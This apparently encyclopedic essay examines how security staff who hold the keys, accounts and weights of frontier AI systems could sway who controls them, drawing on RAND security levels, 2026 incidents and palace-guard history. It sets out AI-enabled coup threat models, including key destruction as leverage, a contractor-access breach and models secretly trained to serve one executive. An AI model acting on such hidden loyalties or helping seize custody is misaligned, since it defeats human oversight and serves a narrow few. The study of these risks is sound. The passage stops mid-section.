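# Security staff and political power over frontier AI systems

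## Who controls access to a frontier AI system

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable AI models of its time, together with the software and computers that run it. A small number of people decide who can access it. They guard the data centre, issue accounts, hold the encryption keys and watch for misuse. Most of this is routine technical work, but it could become political if two people or institutions with a claim to the system had a dispute over it.

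If a company's chief executive and its board each order the access team to lock the other out, company law usually determines which order the team should follow, since in most companies the board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. But an order takes effect only when someone with the right permissions disables an account, cancels a badge or replaces a key. If the two sides dispute whether the board met validly, an administrator may have to decide whether to act well before a court can rule.

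Palace guards have sometimes decided who ruled, because they controlled access to the ruler. Opinions differ on whether the people who guard AI systems could do something similar. Some expect guards to end up choosing who controls whatever they guard. Others see the leaders as the danger and security staff as a check on them. Some expect AI to take over the guards' work, and others expect state security services to hold control regardless of what the companies arrange. Most of the evidence comes from palace guards, armies and the custody of nuclear weapons, so conclusions about AI drawn from it are inferences.

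### Custody and its two powers

The most valuable thing security staff protect is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that together make up the model. A person with access can copy them as files. RAND, a US research organisation, focused its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) on weights because they carry the results of all the data, computing and research that went into training. A frontier model's files run to terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice than copying a document, and a thief would still need computers to run the model.

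Custody means practical control over who can reach, run, copy, change or shut down an AI system. It differs from ownership and formal authority. Board members may have every right to decide what happens to a model without having an account on any server that holds it. Custody includes the power to block others from using the system and the power to operate it for one's own ends. A guard who bars the door of a data centre has some power to block but no power to operate. An engineer who copies the weights and finds enough computers elsewhere gains the power to operate, but the company can still use its own copy.

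"Security staff" here means everyone whose job is to guard, grant, monitor or investigate access. Their "leader" is the person or body they formally serve, whether a chief executive, a board or a head of government. The quarrel above is difficult because the staff have two leaders.

### The people who hold it

AI companies publish little about who reports to whom in their security departments, so the usual arrangements of large technology firms have to serve as a guide.

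Physical guards control doors. They can refuse entry, search bags and escort visitors, and they see who comes and goes. They cannot issue accounts or see what the computers are doing, and their job gives them no way to copy anything. But a guard who lets the wrong person reach the machines may enable that person to copy from them or shut them down. Guards answer to a site security manager, often through a contractor that employs them. Some also protect executives, who may be targets of violence. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the US Department of Justice announced charges against a man who allegedly travelled to San Francisco to kill the head of a major AI company and threw a Molotov cocktail at a residence.

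Cloud and data-centre operators, often separate companies, run the buildings and machines. They can block all use of the system on their machines by cutting the power, severing the network connection or suspending the customer's whole account. They can also see how much computing the customer uses. Whether they could read or copy the weights depends on encryption, especially confidential computing, a set of hardware features meant to hide data even from whoever runs the machine. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, found gaps in the chips now on sale: memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host computer's processor, and commercial designs don't account for physical attacks. An operator's employees take orders from their own managers, and the AI company's chief executive and board can instruct them only through a contract.

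Administrators of identities and encryption keys come closest to having full custody. An identity administrator creates accounts and decides what each account may do. A key administrator manages the secret codes needed to read the stored weights. Together they can grant or refuse access, withdraw it from everyone at once and, unless another rule stops them, give themselves access and then view and copy whatever they like. RAND recommends that a company seeking its highest level of protection keep no backup means of recovering a key. This stops thieves from recovering the key, but it also means that anyone who destroys the only key makes that copy of the weights useless. These administrators usually report to the head of security or the head of infrastructure, who might take different sides in a dispute.

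Monitoring teams read the records of who did what. They see more than almost anyone else, including colleagues' questions to the model where the company logs them. Many can suspend an account when something looks wrong, but few can open one, and they can copy logs but not model weights. They can also let someone continue by not passing an alarm on to the head of security, to whom they normally report, and this is hard to observe.

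Insider-risk investigators examine employees' door records, messages and company laptops, and can recommend that the company suspend or dismiss someone or call the police. They usually cannot run the model or switch it off. They report to the head of security and often to the company's lawyers. An investigation can end a person's access to the system without anyone altering the system, so either side in a leadership dispute would have reason to want the other investigated.

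The head of security, often titled chief security officer, is the person likely to receive both orders in the opening example. This officer approves exceptions to the rules and can reassign most of the staff described so far, except those who work for an outside operator, but may have no personal access to the weights. The officer usually reports to the chief executive or another senior executive, and sometimes also reports separately to a board committee. A draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would also make the chief security officer or the site security manager the accrediting authority, the official who certifies that a facility is fit to hold the most sensitive models.

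Government security officers become involved when a company takes on classified work or asks the state for help with vetting. They report to an agency outside the company and can grant, refuse or withdraw a security clearance, so they can take a person off classified work against the company's wishes. It is unclear how much they will matter. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private vetting can ever be good enough against the most capable states or whether the government must take part. ClearanceJobs, a trade publication for people with clearances, has sketched a hypothetical government AI programme in which cleared engineers and data scientists are the gatekeepers. Legal limits that a government places on access are another source of power, separate from these officers' daily work.

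### Three rules for dividing access

Companies try to keep any one of these people from holding too much, and three long-established rules do most of the work.

Least privilege means giving each person only the access their work requires. For example, an engineer who maintains the billing system gets no account on the servers that hold the model weights. If a criminal steals that engineer's password, or the engineer turns against the company, the weights are still out of reach.

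Separation of duties means dividing a process so that no one person or team controls every stage. For example, one employee approves a request for access, another creates the account, and a colleague from a different team reviews the log. The person who creates accounts would have to recruit or deceive the other two to let in a friend unnoticed.

Multi-party authorization requires several people to approve a sensitive action. If copying the weights to a new data centre needs approval from two of three named officers, one officer alone cannot make the copy, and cannot prevent it if the other two agree. If the company requires all three to approve, each of them gains a veto. When an action needs *k* approvals out of *n*, any *k* officers together can carry it out and any *n* − *k* + 1 can stop it. A stricter rule therefore makes misuse harder, but it also lets a smaller group block the action.

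If changes to senior accounts need the approval of all three officers, a single officer who sympathises with either side in the quarrel between the chief executive and the board can block them. Whoever had access when the quarrel began then keeps it.

### RAND's security levels and what has followed them

The number of these rules a company needs depends on which attackers it expects. RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level could probably withstand. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

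| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of what it adds for people with custody |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks with no particular target | Least privilege; a log of access |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Guarded data centres; a record of visitors and of all sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Multi-party authorization; an insider-threat programme |
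| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level attackers | Occasional integrity tests of employees; a security team with the authority not to compromise on security for other stakeholders |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest state-level attackers | Supervised access for everyone; still heavier guarding |

As a company moves up the table, fewer people have access to the weights, which is the access that matters most, and the security team gains authority over the rest of the staff. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how far to reduce access. Some said that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought so deep a cut unnecessary or infeasible.

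RAND's report covers the theft, copying or imitation of weights, and the insiders it considers are disgruntled employees and people working for outsiders. It was not meant to address an access team acting as a political force, or a chief executive and a board with rival claims to the same system. A company could therefore fully meet one of RAND's higher security levels without having agreed whose orders its access team should obey.

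It is hard to say where companies stand on the scale. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) cites Google's own statement that it had aligned its Gemini 2.5 model with SL2. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives an outsider's estimate of roughly SL3 for the frontier companies. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

The levels are still the common vocabulary, and most later work has built on them. A further RAND report extended the scheme from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind progress in AI. These are much harder to contain because they are held in documents, conversations and people's heads. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) gives organisations practical steps for choosing safeguards at each phase of an AI system's life. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo,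 the first-named author of the 2024 report, calls for a national programme to reach the top level, covering personnel and guarded facilities among other things.

The most detailed treatment of the top level is the standard by Thiergart and colleagues, a preliminary draft from March 2026 by a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the frontier companies. It sorts staff into five sensitivity tiers. Vetting ranges from baseline checks in the lowest tier to interviews with the employee and with referees in the top two. Obligations range from an ordinary confidentiality agreement to restrictions that continue after the person leaves. Two people must authorize critical operations on the most sensitive models. Only members of the top tier may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and they must work in pairs.

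RAND's levels concern keeping weights secret. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues also aims to protect integrity and availability, meaning that nobody should be able to alter or disable a model without authorisation. This makes the power to block relevant, though the main adversaries are still foreign states. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Thiergart's team is now building mock data centres in coordination with the companies.

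### Why the jobs carry more weight in 2026

A security team has more to decide about a model when only some people can use it. Companies test models internally for months before release, as AI Frontiers pointed out in 2025, and in 2026 they have also begun to release some of their strongest models to selected users first. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, opened its Mythos Preview model in April to a limited group under a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives vetted cyber defenders versions of its models with fewer restrictions on security work. The people who draw up these lists, check applicants and remove users who break the terms decide who outside the company can use the model while the list is in force.

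The lists can fail. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in which a group of unauthorized users used access that Anthropic had given a contractor to reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. The essay argues that models used only inside the companies need even stronger protection, because some lack the safeguards of the public versions and some can reach the systems used to train new models.

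In October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of intercepting, or trying to intercept, oral communications (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found an encrypted recorder around 30 September in a USB port behind a television in a San Francisco conference room used by company executives. The engineer had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and was not authorized to enter the room. CBS News reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* that, according to prosecutors, executives had met government officials there around the time the device was installed.

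The company's response illustrates the work investigators do. It traced the listening device using its own AI models, put a camera in the room, referred the matter to the FBI and dismissed the engineer, according to the Associated Press report *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. The camera allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

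The allegations are unproven, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. In a November filing, prosecutors said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations on his computer, many touching on possible trade secrets; he denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, 2026). But prosecutors had also told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government. On 24 November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January unless the defence obtains a delay (The Times of Israel, *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*).

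Officials still took up the case quickly. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and chair of a new White House body called the Super Intelligence Force, cited it when he said that companies and the government must guard against both commercial and state-sponsored espionage. Asianet Newsable noted that he did not say a state was behind this case. Whatever the court decides, the case gives companies a reason to monitor their employees more closely and the government a reason to take part.

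### When security staff would be decisive

Lists of approved users and closer monitoring of employees give security staff more influence, but almost everyone in a company has some influence, so this is weak evidence that they are a decisive political actor. They would be decisive if a different choice on their part would have changed who controls the system.

In the opening quarrel, whether security staff are decisive depends on whether anyone could replace them in time and whether the delay itself changes who wins. Suppose an administrator carries out the board's order and locks out the chief executive. If a colleague with the same permissions would otherwise have done it an hour later, the administrator's refusal would not have changed the outcome. Now suppose the only three people who can change the senior accounts all side with the chief executive, and the board cannot work around them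 before its members back down or lose their majority. Those three are decisive because their actions keep the chief executive in control. Staff can also be decisive by obeying. If the board would have lost without its access team, the team determined the result by following orders.

Ordinary theft does not change who controls a frontier AI system. Someone who copies the weights and sells them may do enormous harm, but the same people still run the company's system. Ordinary sabotage does not settle who is in control either, because a wrecked model is no more useful to one claimant than to another. Either act could still be part of a bid for control. For example, an administrator who manages the system's keys might threaten to destroy the last one unless the chief executive resigns. If the chief executive resigns because of that threat, the administrator has been decisive in changing who is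 in charge.

Neither of the year's two incidents meets this standard. The users who reached Mythos Preview could operate the model to a limited extent, but Anthropic still controlled it. If the allegations are true, the OpenAI engineer gathered information about the company's plans but gained no say in who ran its systems. The staff who caught him protected the existing leadership, but as far as anyone has reported, nobody was contesting that leadership at the time.

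## The view that guards come to decide who rules

People in ancient Rome often contested the leadership, and at least three times the emperor's own guards decided who won. The Praetorian Guard was a corps of several thousand soldiers that Augustus, the first emperor, set up to protect himself and his family. It answered to one or two commanders called prefects. Emperors soon used it for political espionage, firefighting and security at the games as well (Bingham 1997, *The praetorian guard in the political and social life of Julio-Claudian Rome*). Most of the army was on the frontiers, so the guard was usually the strongest armed force in the capital.

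According to this view, guards end up choosing rulers because protecting a ruler requires weapons, knowledge of his movements and permission to stand close to him, all of which are just as useful for killing or replacing him. Edward Gibbon, the eighteenth-century historian of Rome's decline, argued in a passage reprinted by the military history website Weapons and Warfare that the guards could hardly fail to notice that the emperor, the Senate, the treasury and the capital were all under their control. Even strong emperors therefore had to flatter them, overlook their offences and pay them.

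### What the guard's support cost

Modern reconstructions put a guardsman's pay at about 3,000 sesterces a year until the emperor Domitian raised army pay in the 80s, and at about 4,000 from then until 193. *Roman army pay scales revisited* concedes that no conclusive new evidence has appeared since 1992 and that some scholars reject the underlying model. One find fits the lower figure. Tripp (2023), in *Another Day, Another Denarius*, describes a soldier who died at Herculaneum in the eruption of Vesuvius, with equipment of a kind associated with the guard. He was carrying coins worth 248 sesterces, which the museum there identifies as a month's pay. A year's pay at that rate would come to 2,976 sesterces.

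In AD 41 a group of conspirators, some of them guardsmen, killed the emperor Caligula. According to Suetonius, in *The Life of Claudius*, Caligula's uncle Claudius hid behind a curtain, where a soldier noticed his feet, pulled him out and hailed him as emperor. The guards then carried Claudius to their camp, while the consuls and the Senate held the Forum with the city's other troops and hoped to restore the republic. The senators quarrelled, a crowd outside called for Claudius, and the next day he let the guards swear allegiance and promised each of them 15,000 sesterces. According to the historian Ross Cowan, in *Grim Guardians*, most of the guards had no part in the murder, and they backed Claudius partly to keep their jobs, since a republic would have had no emperor to guard.

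The guards next intervened in 68, when several armies had turned against Nero. The prefect Nymphidius Sabinus persuaded them that the emperor had already fled and that they should proclaim Galba, a governor in Spain. He promised each man 7,500 drachmas, or 30,000 sesterces, which nobody ever paid. Plutarch, in *Galba* (translated 1926), called the sum impossible to raise without doing more harm than Nero had done. Nymphidius then tried to become emperor himself. According to Plutarch, on the evening before his supporters were to proclaim him, a senior officer reproached the guards for changing sides so often in so short a time, and they killed Nymphidius.

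Galba refused to pay. According to Suetonius in *The Life of Galba*, he said that he chose his soldiers and did not buy them, and he dismissed many guardsmen as suspected supporters of Nymphidius. The guards would have settled for what Nero had given them, and Plutarch reports that they took the refusal as a precedent for later emperors. Tacitus, in *The Histories* (translated 2016), thought that even a small gift would have won them over.

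A senator named Otho, who had hoped to become Galba's heir, was more generous. Whenever Galba dined at his house, an associate of Otho's gave each man of the cohort on guard a gold piece worth 100 sesterces. Otho also bought a farm for a bodyguard who was quarrelling with a neighbour over a boundary. One of his freedmen then recruited two junior officers of the guard, who recruited others. On 15 January 69, 23 guardsmen hailed Otho as emperor in the street and carried him to the camp. About as many joined them on the way. The officer on duty was afraid to resist. Soldiers killed Galba the same day.

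In 193 the guard came close to selling the throne openly. Conspirators including the prefect Laetus killed the emperor Commodus on the last night of 192 and offered the throne to Pertinax, an elderly general, who promised each guardsman 12,000 sesterces. Cassius Dio says in *Roman History* (translated 1927) that Pertinax found only a million sesterces in the treasury, enough for 83 men at that rate, and raised the rest by selling Commodus's statues, horses and furniture. But he also stopped the soldiers from plundering. After he had ruled for 87 days, about 200 of them marched into the palace and killed him.

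Pertinax's father-in-law, Sulpicianus, was in the guards' camp and asked them to make him emperor. Didius Julianus, a rich senator, arrived at the gate and bid against him, with soldiers carrying the offers back and forth. Sulpicianus had reached 20,000 sesterces per guard when Julianus raised the bid to 25,000, shouting the figure and showing it on his fingers. The guards took the higher offer, partly because Julianus had warned them that Sulpicianus might avenge his son-in-law. Dio was a senator in Rome at the time, but he was not in the camp, and he disliked Julianus, whom he had opposed in the courts. Herodian, in *History of the Emperors*, also describes an auction, so the bidding probably took place, even if Dio made it sound more sordid than it was.

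| Date | Claimant | Offer to each guardsman | As a share of annual pay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Claudius | 15,000 sesterces | 5 years | Ruled for 13 years |
| 68 | Galba | 30,000 sesterces, never paid | 10 years | Killed after about seven months |
| 68–69 | Otho | 100 sesterces at each dinner, and private gifts | About 12 days each time | Ruled for three months |
| January 193 | Pertinax | 12,000 sesterces | 3 years | Killed after 87 days |
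| March 193 | Sulpicianus | 20,000 sesterces | 5 years | Outbid |
| March 193 | Julianus | 25,000 sesterces | 6¼ years | Killed after 66 days |

The guard was decisive for Claudius, Otho and Julianus, none of whom had an army of his own near Rome. Its part in Galba's rise is less clear, because Nero's position was already desperate when the guard deserted him. Large payments to the guard did not secure a long reign, since Otho and Julianus both lost to armies from the frontier within months.

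### How protection becomes influence

The guards' first advantage was their physical closeness to the emperor. The prefect Sejanus had gathered their scattered cohorts into one walled camp at the edge of Rome in AD 23, and one cohort was always on duty at the palace. Pertinax did not learn that the 200 soldiers were coming until they were already on the palace hill. Dio thought Pertinax could probably have had them killed, since he had the night guard and some cavalry at hand, but Pertinax went out to reason with them.

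Guards also controlled who could reach the emperor. When the 200 came for Pertinax, none of the guards on duty stopped them, and the palace porters opened every door. Julianus later fitted the palace with strong gates because he believed that locked doors would have saved Pertinax, though they would not have helped if the porters had unlocked them. Guards who controlled access to the emperor could also claim to speak for him. Caligula's killers kept a crowd away by pretending that he wanted to be alone. Before Pertinax's death, Laetus had many guardsmen executed and pretended that the emperor had ordered it, which frightened the others into turning on Pertinax.

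Early knowledge of a ruler's death was valuable because whoever learned of it first could choose a successor while everyone else still obeyed the old ruler. Commodus's killers knew this and hid his body from the ordinary guards. Herodian, in *History of the Roman Empire* (translated 1961), says that they wrapped it in bed linen and had two slaves carry it out as laundry, past guards who were drunk or dozing. They could then present the guards with a successor they had already chosen, Pertinax, who went to the camp before the Senate. Nymphidius achieved something similar by falsely telling the guards that Nero had gone.

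The guards could act before anyone else. A legion on the Rhine needed weeks to reach Rome, while Otho's supporters needed only a few hours to seize power. In Tacitus's account, Otho reasons that he must act while the old emperor's authority is weak and his heir's is not yet established.

Each payment raised the guards' expectations for the next succession. Suetonius calls Claudius the first of the Caesars to secure the troops' loyalty with a bribe. By 68 the guards regarded such a gift as a debt, and even an emperor's defenders had to offer them money. On the day of Otho's coup, Galba's adopted heir, Piso, stood on the palace steps and promised the guards more for staying loyal than they would get for treason. Soldiers who are paid whenever the ruler changes have less reason to keep any one ruler alive.

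### Why a disputed succession matters most

These advantages existed every day, but they mattered most when it was unclear who should rule next. Suppose that a claimant will win with probability *p* if the guard supports him and *q* if it doesn't, and that the throne is worth *V* to him. The guard's support is then worth (*p* − *q*) × *V*. An undisputed heir with an army behind him will probably win anyway, so *p* and *q* are almost equal and the guard can ask for little. Otho had almost no chance without the guard, so *q* was close to zero and its support was worth nearly *p* × *V* to him.

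Trajan became emperor in 98 as the adopted heir of his predecessor and the commander of an army on the Rhine. According to an account of his accession on Weapons and Warfare, he paid the soldiers only half the usual gift but paid civilians theirs in full, apparently to show that he was not buying the army's support. Galba had insulted the guards similarly and was killed for it. The difference was that Galba was old, had only just named an heir, and faced a mutiny on the Rhine and a rival in Rome who was ready to pay.

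A second bidder raises the price further, because the guard can then collect at least what the losing side would have paid. A dispute also weakens ordinary discipline, because a soldier who disobeys one of two claimants can say he was loyal to the right one, whereas disobeying the only emperor is mutiny. In the formal models of this bargain that political scientists have developed since 2015, the guards' expectations about who will win are also central.

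### Samarra, Chang'an and Constantinople

Guards outside Rome gained power in similar ways. The caliph al-Mu'tasim, who ruled the Abbasid empire from 833 to 842, built a guard largely out of Turkish soldiers he had bought or recruited in Central Asia. He hoped that outsiders would depend on him alone, and he moved with them from Baghdad to a new capital at Samarra. In 861 Turkish guards killed his son, the caliph al-Mutawakkil, who was threatening the estates of one of their commanders. Al-Mutawakkil's eldest son, al-Muntasir, feared losing the succession and was probably involved.

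Al-Muntasir died after six months as caliph. The Turkish commanders passed over al-Mutawakkil's other sons, who might have avenged their father, and chose a cousin, al-Musta'in. When he fled to Baghdad in 865, the troops who had stayed in Samarra released one of the rejected sons, al-Mu'tazz, from prison, proclaimed him caliph and besieged Baghdad until al-Musta'in gave up the throne. The troops deposed al-Mu'tazz in 869 because he couldn't pay them, and in 870 they killed his successor. The turmoil eased only when a member of the ruling family, al-Muwaffaq, became the army's effective commander and gave it a long war to fight in southern Iraq.

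Control of access mattered more in Tang China than at Samarra, where the guards' power rested mainly on force and unpaid wages. After mutinous troops drove Emperor Dezong from his capital, Chang'an, in 783, he came to distrust his generals and put the Shence Army, the main force protecting the palace, under eunuchs. Eunuchs already ran the inner palace and carried the emperor's documents, so they now controlled access to him, his messages and the troops guarding him. They decided most of the successions between 820 and 888. In 840, as Emperor Wenzong lay dying, two eunuch commanders set aside the designated heir and used an edict in the emperor's name to install Wenzong's brother.

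Emperor Wenzong had tried to get rid of the eunuchs five years earlier. His officials invited the leading eunuchs to see a supposedly miraculous fall of sweet dew in a courtyard where armed men were hiding. The eunuchs noticed the trap, hurried the emperor back into the inner palace and sent the Shence Army to kill the officials. Once they held the emperor, nobody could give a lawful order against them.

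The Janissaries, the Ottoman sultan's standing infantry, received a gift at each accession, much as the Praetorians did. When Mehmed II died in 1481, his grand vizier concealed the death, apparently to give the prince he favoured time to reach Constantinople. The Janissaries found out, killed the vizier and supported the other prince, Bayezid. In 1512 they helped force Bayezid to abdicate in favour of his son Selim. In 1622 they deposed Osman II, whom they suspected of planning to replace them, and he was dead within days. But they always chose a member of the Ottoman family. When they rebelled in 1808, Mahmud II had his brother killed, leaving himself the only living male of the dynasty, and the rebels kept him on the throne.

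Guards usually had to choose among people who already had some claim to rule. The Samarra guards had to choose an Abbasid, and the eunuchs at the Tang court a Tang prince, because the rest of each empire would not have obeyed anyone else. The rulers they controlled could outlast several commanders.

### Armies that broke the guards

An outside force could end a guard's power quickly. After the sale of the throne in 193, three provincial governors, each with three legions, moved to take it from Julianus. Septimius Severus was the closest to Rome. The Praetorians had grown used to comfort, and Dio recalled senators laughing at the guards' attempts to prepare for battle. Severus wrote to the guards that they would come to no harm if they kept the peace and surrendered Pertinax's killers. They arrested the killers, and the Senate condemned Julianus, ending his reign after 66 days.

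Severus executed the killers. Cassius Dio describes how Severus then summoned the other guardsmen to a meeting outside the city, surrounded them with his own troops, took their weapons and horses and banished them from Rome. According to *Aspects of the Severan Field Army* (Cowan 2002), he rebuilt the guard mainly from the army he had brought from the Danube and opened later vacancies to men from all the legions.

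Severus replaced the guardsmen, but the new men had the same access, weapons and expectation of payment that had made the old ones dangerous. In 217 their prefect, Macrinus, had Severus's son Caracalla murdered and took the throne. In 238 guardsmen helped to kill one emperor during a siege, then killed two more in Rome and installed the young Gordian III.

Mahmud II went further in 1826 and abolished the Janissaries. He had spent years putting loyal officers in charge of the corps, strengthening the artillery and winning over religious leaders. When he announced a new drilled force, the Janissaries rebelled. His gunners shelled their barracks, and his troops killed thousands of them. Rulers who need an outside army to free them from their guards may not be safe from that army afterwards. In China, the warlord Zhu Wen massacred the palace eunuchs in 903, had the emperor killed the next year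 and took the throne in 907.

### The guards who stayed out

These guards are famous because they intervened, which makes intervention look more common than it was. Historians have little to write about a succession in which the guards obeyed the heir. From Tiberius in AD 14 to Severus in 193, Rome had roughly 19 accessions (depending on how one counts joint emperors), and the Praetorians were clearly decisive in three. No claimant took the throne through them between 69 and 192, although in 97 they forced Nerva to hand over Domitian's killers.

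Some guards have never chosen a ruler. The US Secret Service has protected presidents full-time since 1902. Since then, three presidents have died in office, one has resigned, and the losing side has disputed the elections of 2000 and 2020. The Swiss Guard has protected popes since 1506, and in 1527 most of its men in Rome died fighting so that Clement VII could escape. Like the Praetorians, both guards are close to the ruler, control access to him and learn of events early.

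These advantages can still matter. During the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Vice-President Mike Pence was due to preside over the count of electoral votes. His counsel later testified that Pence refused to get into a Secret Service car because he worried the driver would take him away from the building. Nobody has shown that the agents intended anything except his safety. But if they had driven him away, they might have delayed the transfer of power without meaning to.

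The clearest difference from Rome is that someone other than the guards chooses the ruler, by a procedure that nearly everyone accepts. When John F. Kennedy died in 1963, Lyndon Johnson was already next in line under the Constitution, so Kennedy's Secret Service agents had nothing to decide. The cardinals elect the pope, and Swiss Guards swear to serve the College of Cardinals while there is no pope, so they know in advance whose orders to follow. Members of both units get no bonus from the winner and can expect to keep their jobs whoever is chosen. Both units are also small. The Secret Service could not hold Washington against the police and the army, and the Swiss Guard would struggle to impose a pope on a worldwide church.

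It is hard to tell which of these differences matters most, since stable institutions tend to have all of them. But for most of the second century, the same kind of Praetorian guard, in the same camp and with the same custom of payment, accepted one adopted heir after another. This suggests that an agreed succession is the most important condition, though the evidence isn't conclusive, because those heirs generally had the support of the frontier armies too.

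### The same mechanisms at an AI developer

No writer on AI appears to have argued at length that security staff will come to choose who controls a frontier system, so applying the pattern to an AI developer is an inference from the history. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study by the research organisation Forethought, warns instead that chief executives or officials may demand exclusive access to the best models, citing security or productivity.

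A disputed dismissal of a chief executive is the nearest equivalent to a contested throne. A board that plans to dismiss someone normally wants that person's accounts disabled at the same moment, so at least one administrator may have to know beforehand. That administrator could warn the chief executive, just as a sober guard might have stopped the slaves with the laundry. Once the dispute begins, the access team can act before any court does. Like Laetus, it could claim to be following instructions from a leader whom nobody else can reach.

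Physical closeness matters less than it did in Rome. An administrator can disable an account from another city, and there may be more than one copy of the model. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that companies keep model weights in data centres and sometimes still on researchers' own machines. A team that controls one site may therefore not control the system.

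Security staff would be cheaper to pay off than Roman soldiers, but the payment would be harder to hide. A Roman claimant had to satisfy thousands of armed men. A chief executive might need only two of the three officers who can approve a change to senior accounts, and could offer them shares or a promotion. Julianus could shout his bid because nobody in Rome was strong enough that day to punish him. An executive would risk a lawsuit or prosecution and would probably leave a written record.

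The access team might also gain control at first and lose it within days. Courts, investors, cloud operators and the company's other employees could reverse the outcome, as the legions on the frontier could. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. No public report describes the people who managed accounts and keys as having a decisive role. They would matter more if someone could do something irreversible in those five days, such as copying the weights or destroying the only key. Whether this would give anyone lasting control depends on how useful custody is without the rest of the company. The custody of nuclear weapons helps to answer that question.

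If a chief executive died, the board would usually appoint a successor, and the security staff would have no more to decide than Kennedy's agents did. The death could cause trouble if the executive had been one of the people whose approval the system required. Under a rule that needs two approvals out of three, one death gives each surviving officer a veto. If the rule required all three, nobody could approve anything until the company replaced the missing officer, which might itself need three approvals. If the board were split into two factions, both would then want the surviving officers on their side. The first person to learn of the death might also be able to use the executive's accounts while they still worked.

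A government takeover would look more like the arrival of Severus. The state already has considerable influence over who may use the strongest models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes a US executive order under which the government alone would get a "voluntary" early preview of some models, and an export-control directive that shows how much control Washington can have over AI companies. *The Model You Downloaded*, from the newsletter siliconsandstudio, says that an export-control order in June 2026 took two frontier models offline for every user for eighteen days because nobody could check users' nationality fast enough. If that account is right, the companies obeyed, and their limited ability to check users determined how many people lost the service.

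Security staff could still affect how a takeover went. They would probably hear of the order early, since officials would need someone to hand over accounts and keys. They could cooperate before the board had decided what to do, or delay while its lawyers went to court. They might also try to bargain for their own positions, but the government could replace them with its own people once it had the keys. The Praetorians surrendered Pertinax's killers because Severus had promised not to harm the others, but he then dismissed them all.

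## The view that leaders are the danger and security staff the check

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry more about the people guards obey than about the guards. In a study Forethought published in April 2025, they argue that the people most likely to seize power with the help of AI are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They think this could happen even in an established democracy. Much of the history of palace guards, however, supports Severus, who distrusted his own guards.

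On this view, security staff matter because they can refuse orders. The study claims that people's reluctance to obey illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power, and that a company's security has to hold against its own senior executives. The role of security staff as a check follows from these claims, though the study doesn't state it explicitly.

### Why leaders are the likeliest to try

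The study concerns AI systems far more capable than those of 2025, able to outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. A thief would have to get past the security department to obtain such a system, while a chief executive could ask for it. Chief executives also decide who works on what and how much computing power each project gets. A head of state can tell an agency which system to buy and whose orders the system should follow.

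Forethought regards senior executives as the most serious insider threat to an AI company's security. They may already have broad permissions, or can demand them. They could then run a version of a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, or train later models to serve them secretly. RAND's security levels are aimed at other insiders. A company guards against those insiders by giving its managers more control over access, which helps little if a manager is the threat.

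In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson says he doesn't think anyone at the leading companies is planning a coup. The danger would build up gradually, as people who want more influence use AI to gain it. A leader might at first want only a little more power, or might come to believe that a catastrophe will follow if someone else has it. Security staff might therefore receive a series of requests for slightly more access, each with a plausible reason, and never an order that looks like part of a coup.

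Some of OpenAI's founders had a similar worry. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published in October 2025, quotes an email from Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Sutskever warned against any arrangement that would let one person make himself a dictator.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson explained that heads of state and heads of companies would face different obstacles. A president can work in the open by arguing that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief. The head of a company has no such claim, so he would have to hide any loyalty to himself that he built into the company's models. If anyone kept a copy of the weights, a new test might expose him years later. For security staff, this suggests that the main difficulty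 would be refusing a president's order that looks lawful, or finding out what a chief executive was doing.

### Exclusive access

A person or small group has exclusive access when they can use AI capabilities much stronger than anyone else's. Forethought expects fewer companies, and fewer people inside each company, to have access to the strongest AI. Some companies may no longer be able to afford frontier models, one company may pull ahead once AI speeds up AI research, and a government may merge the remaining projects. Inside a company, many researchers currently need the best models to do their work. If AI takes over the research, the company will have less reason to give them access.

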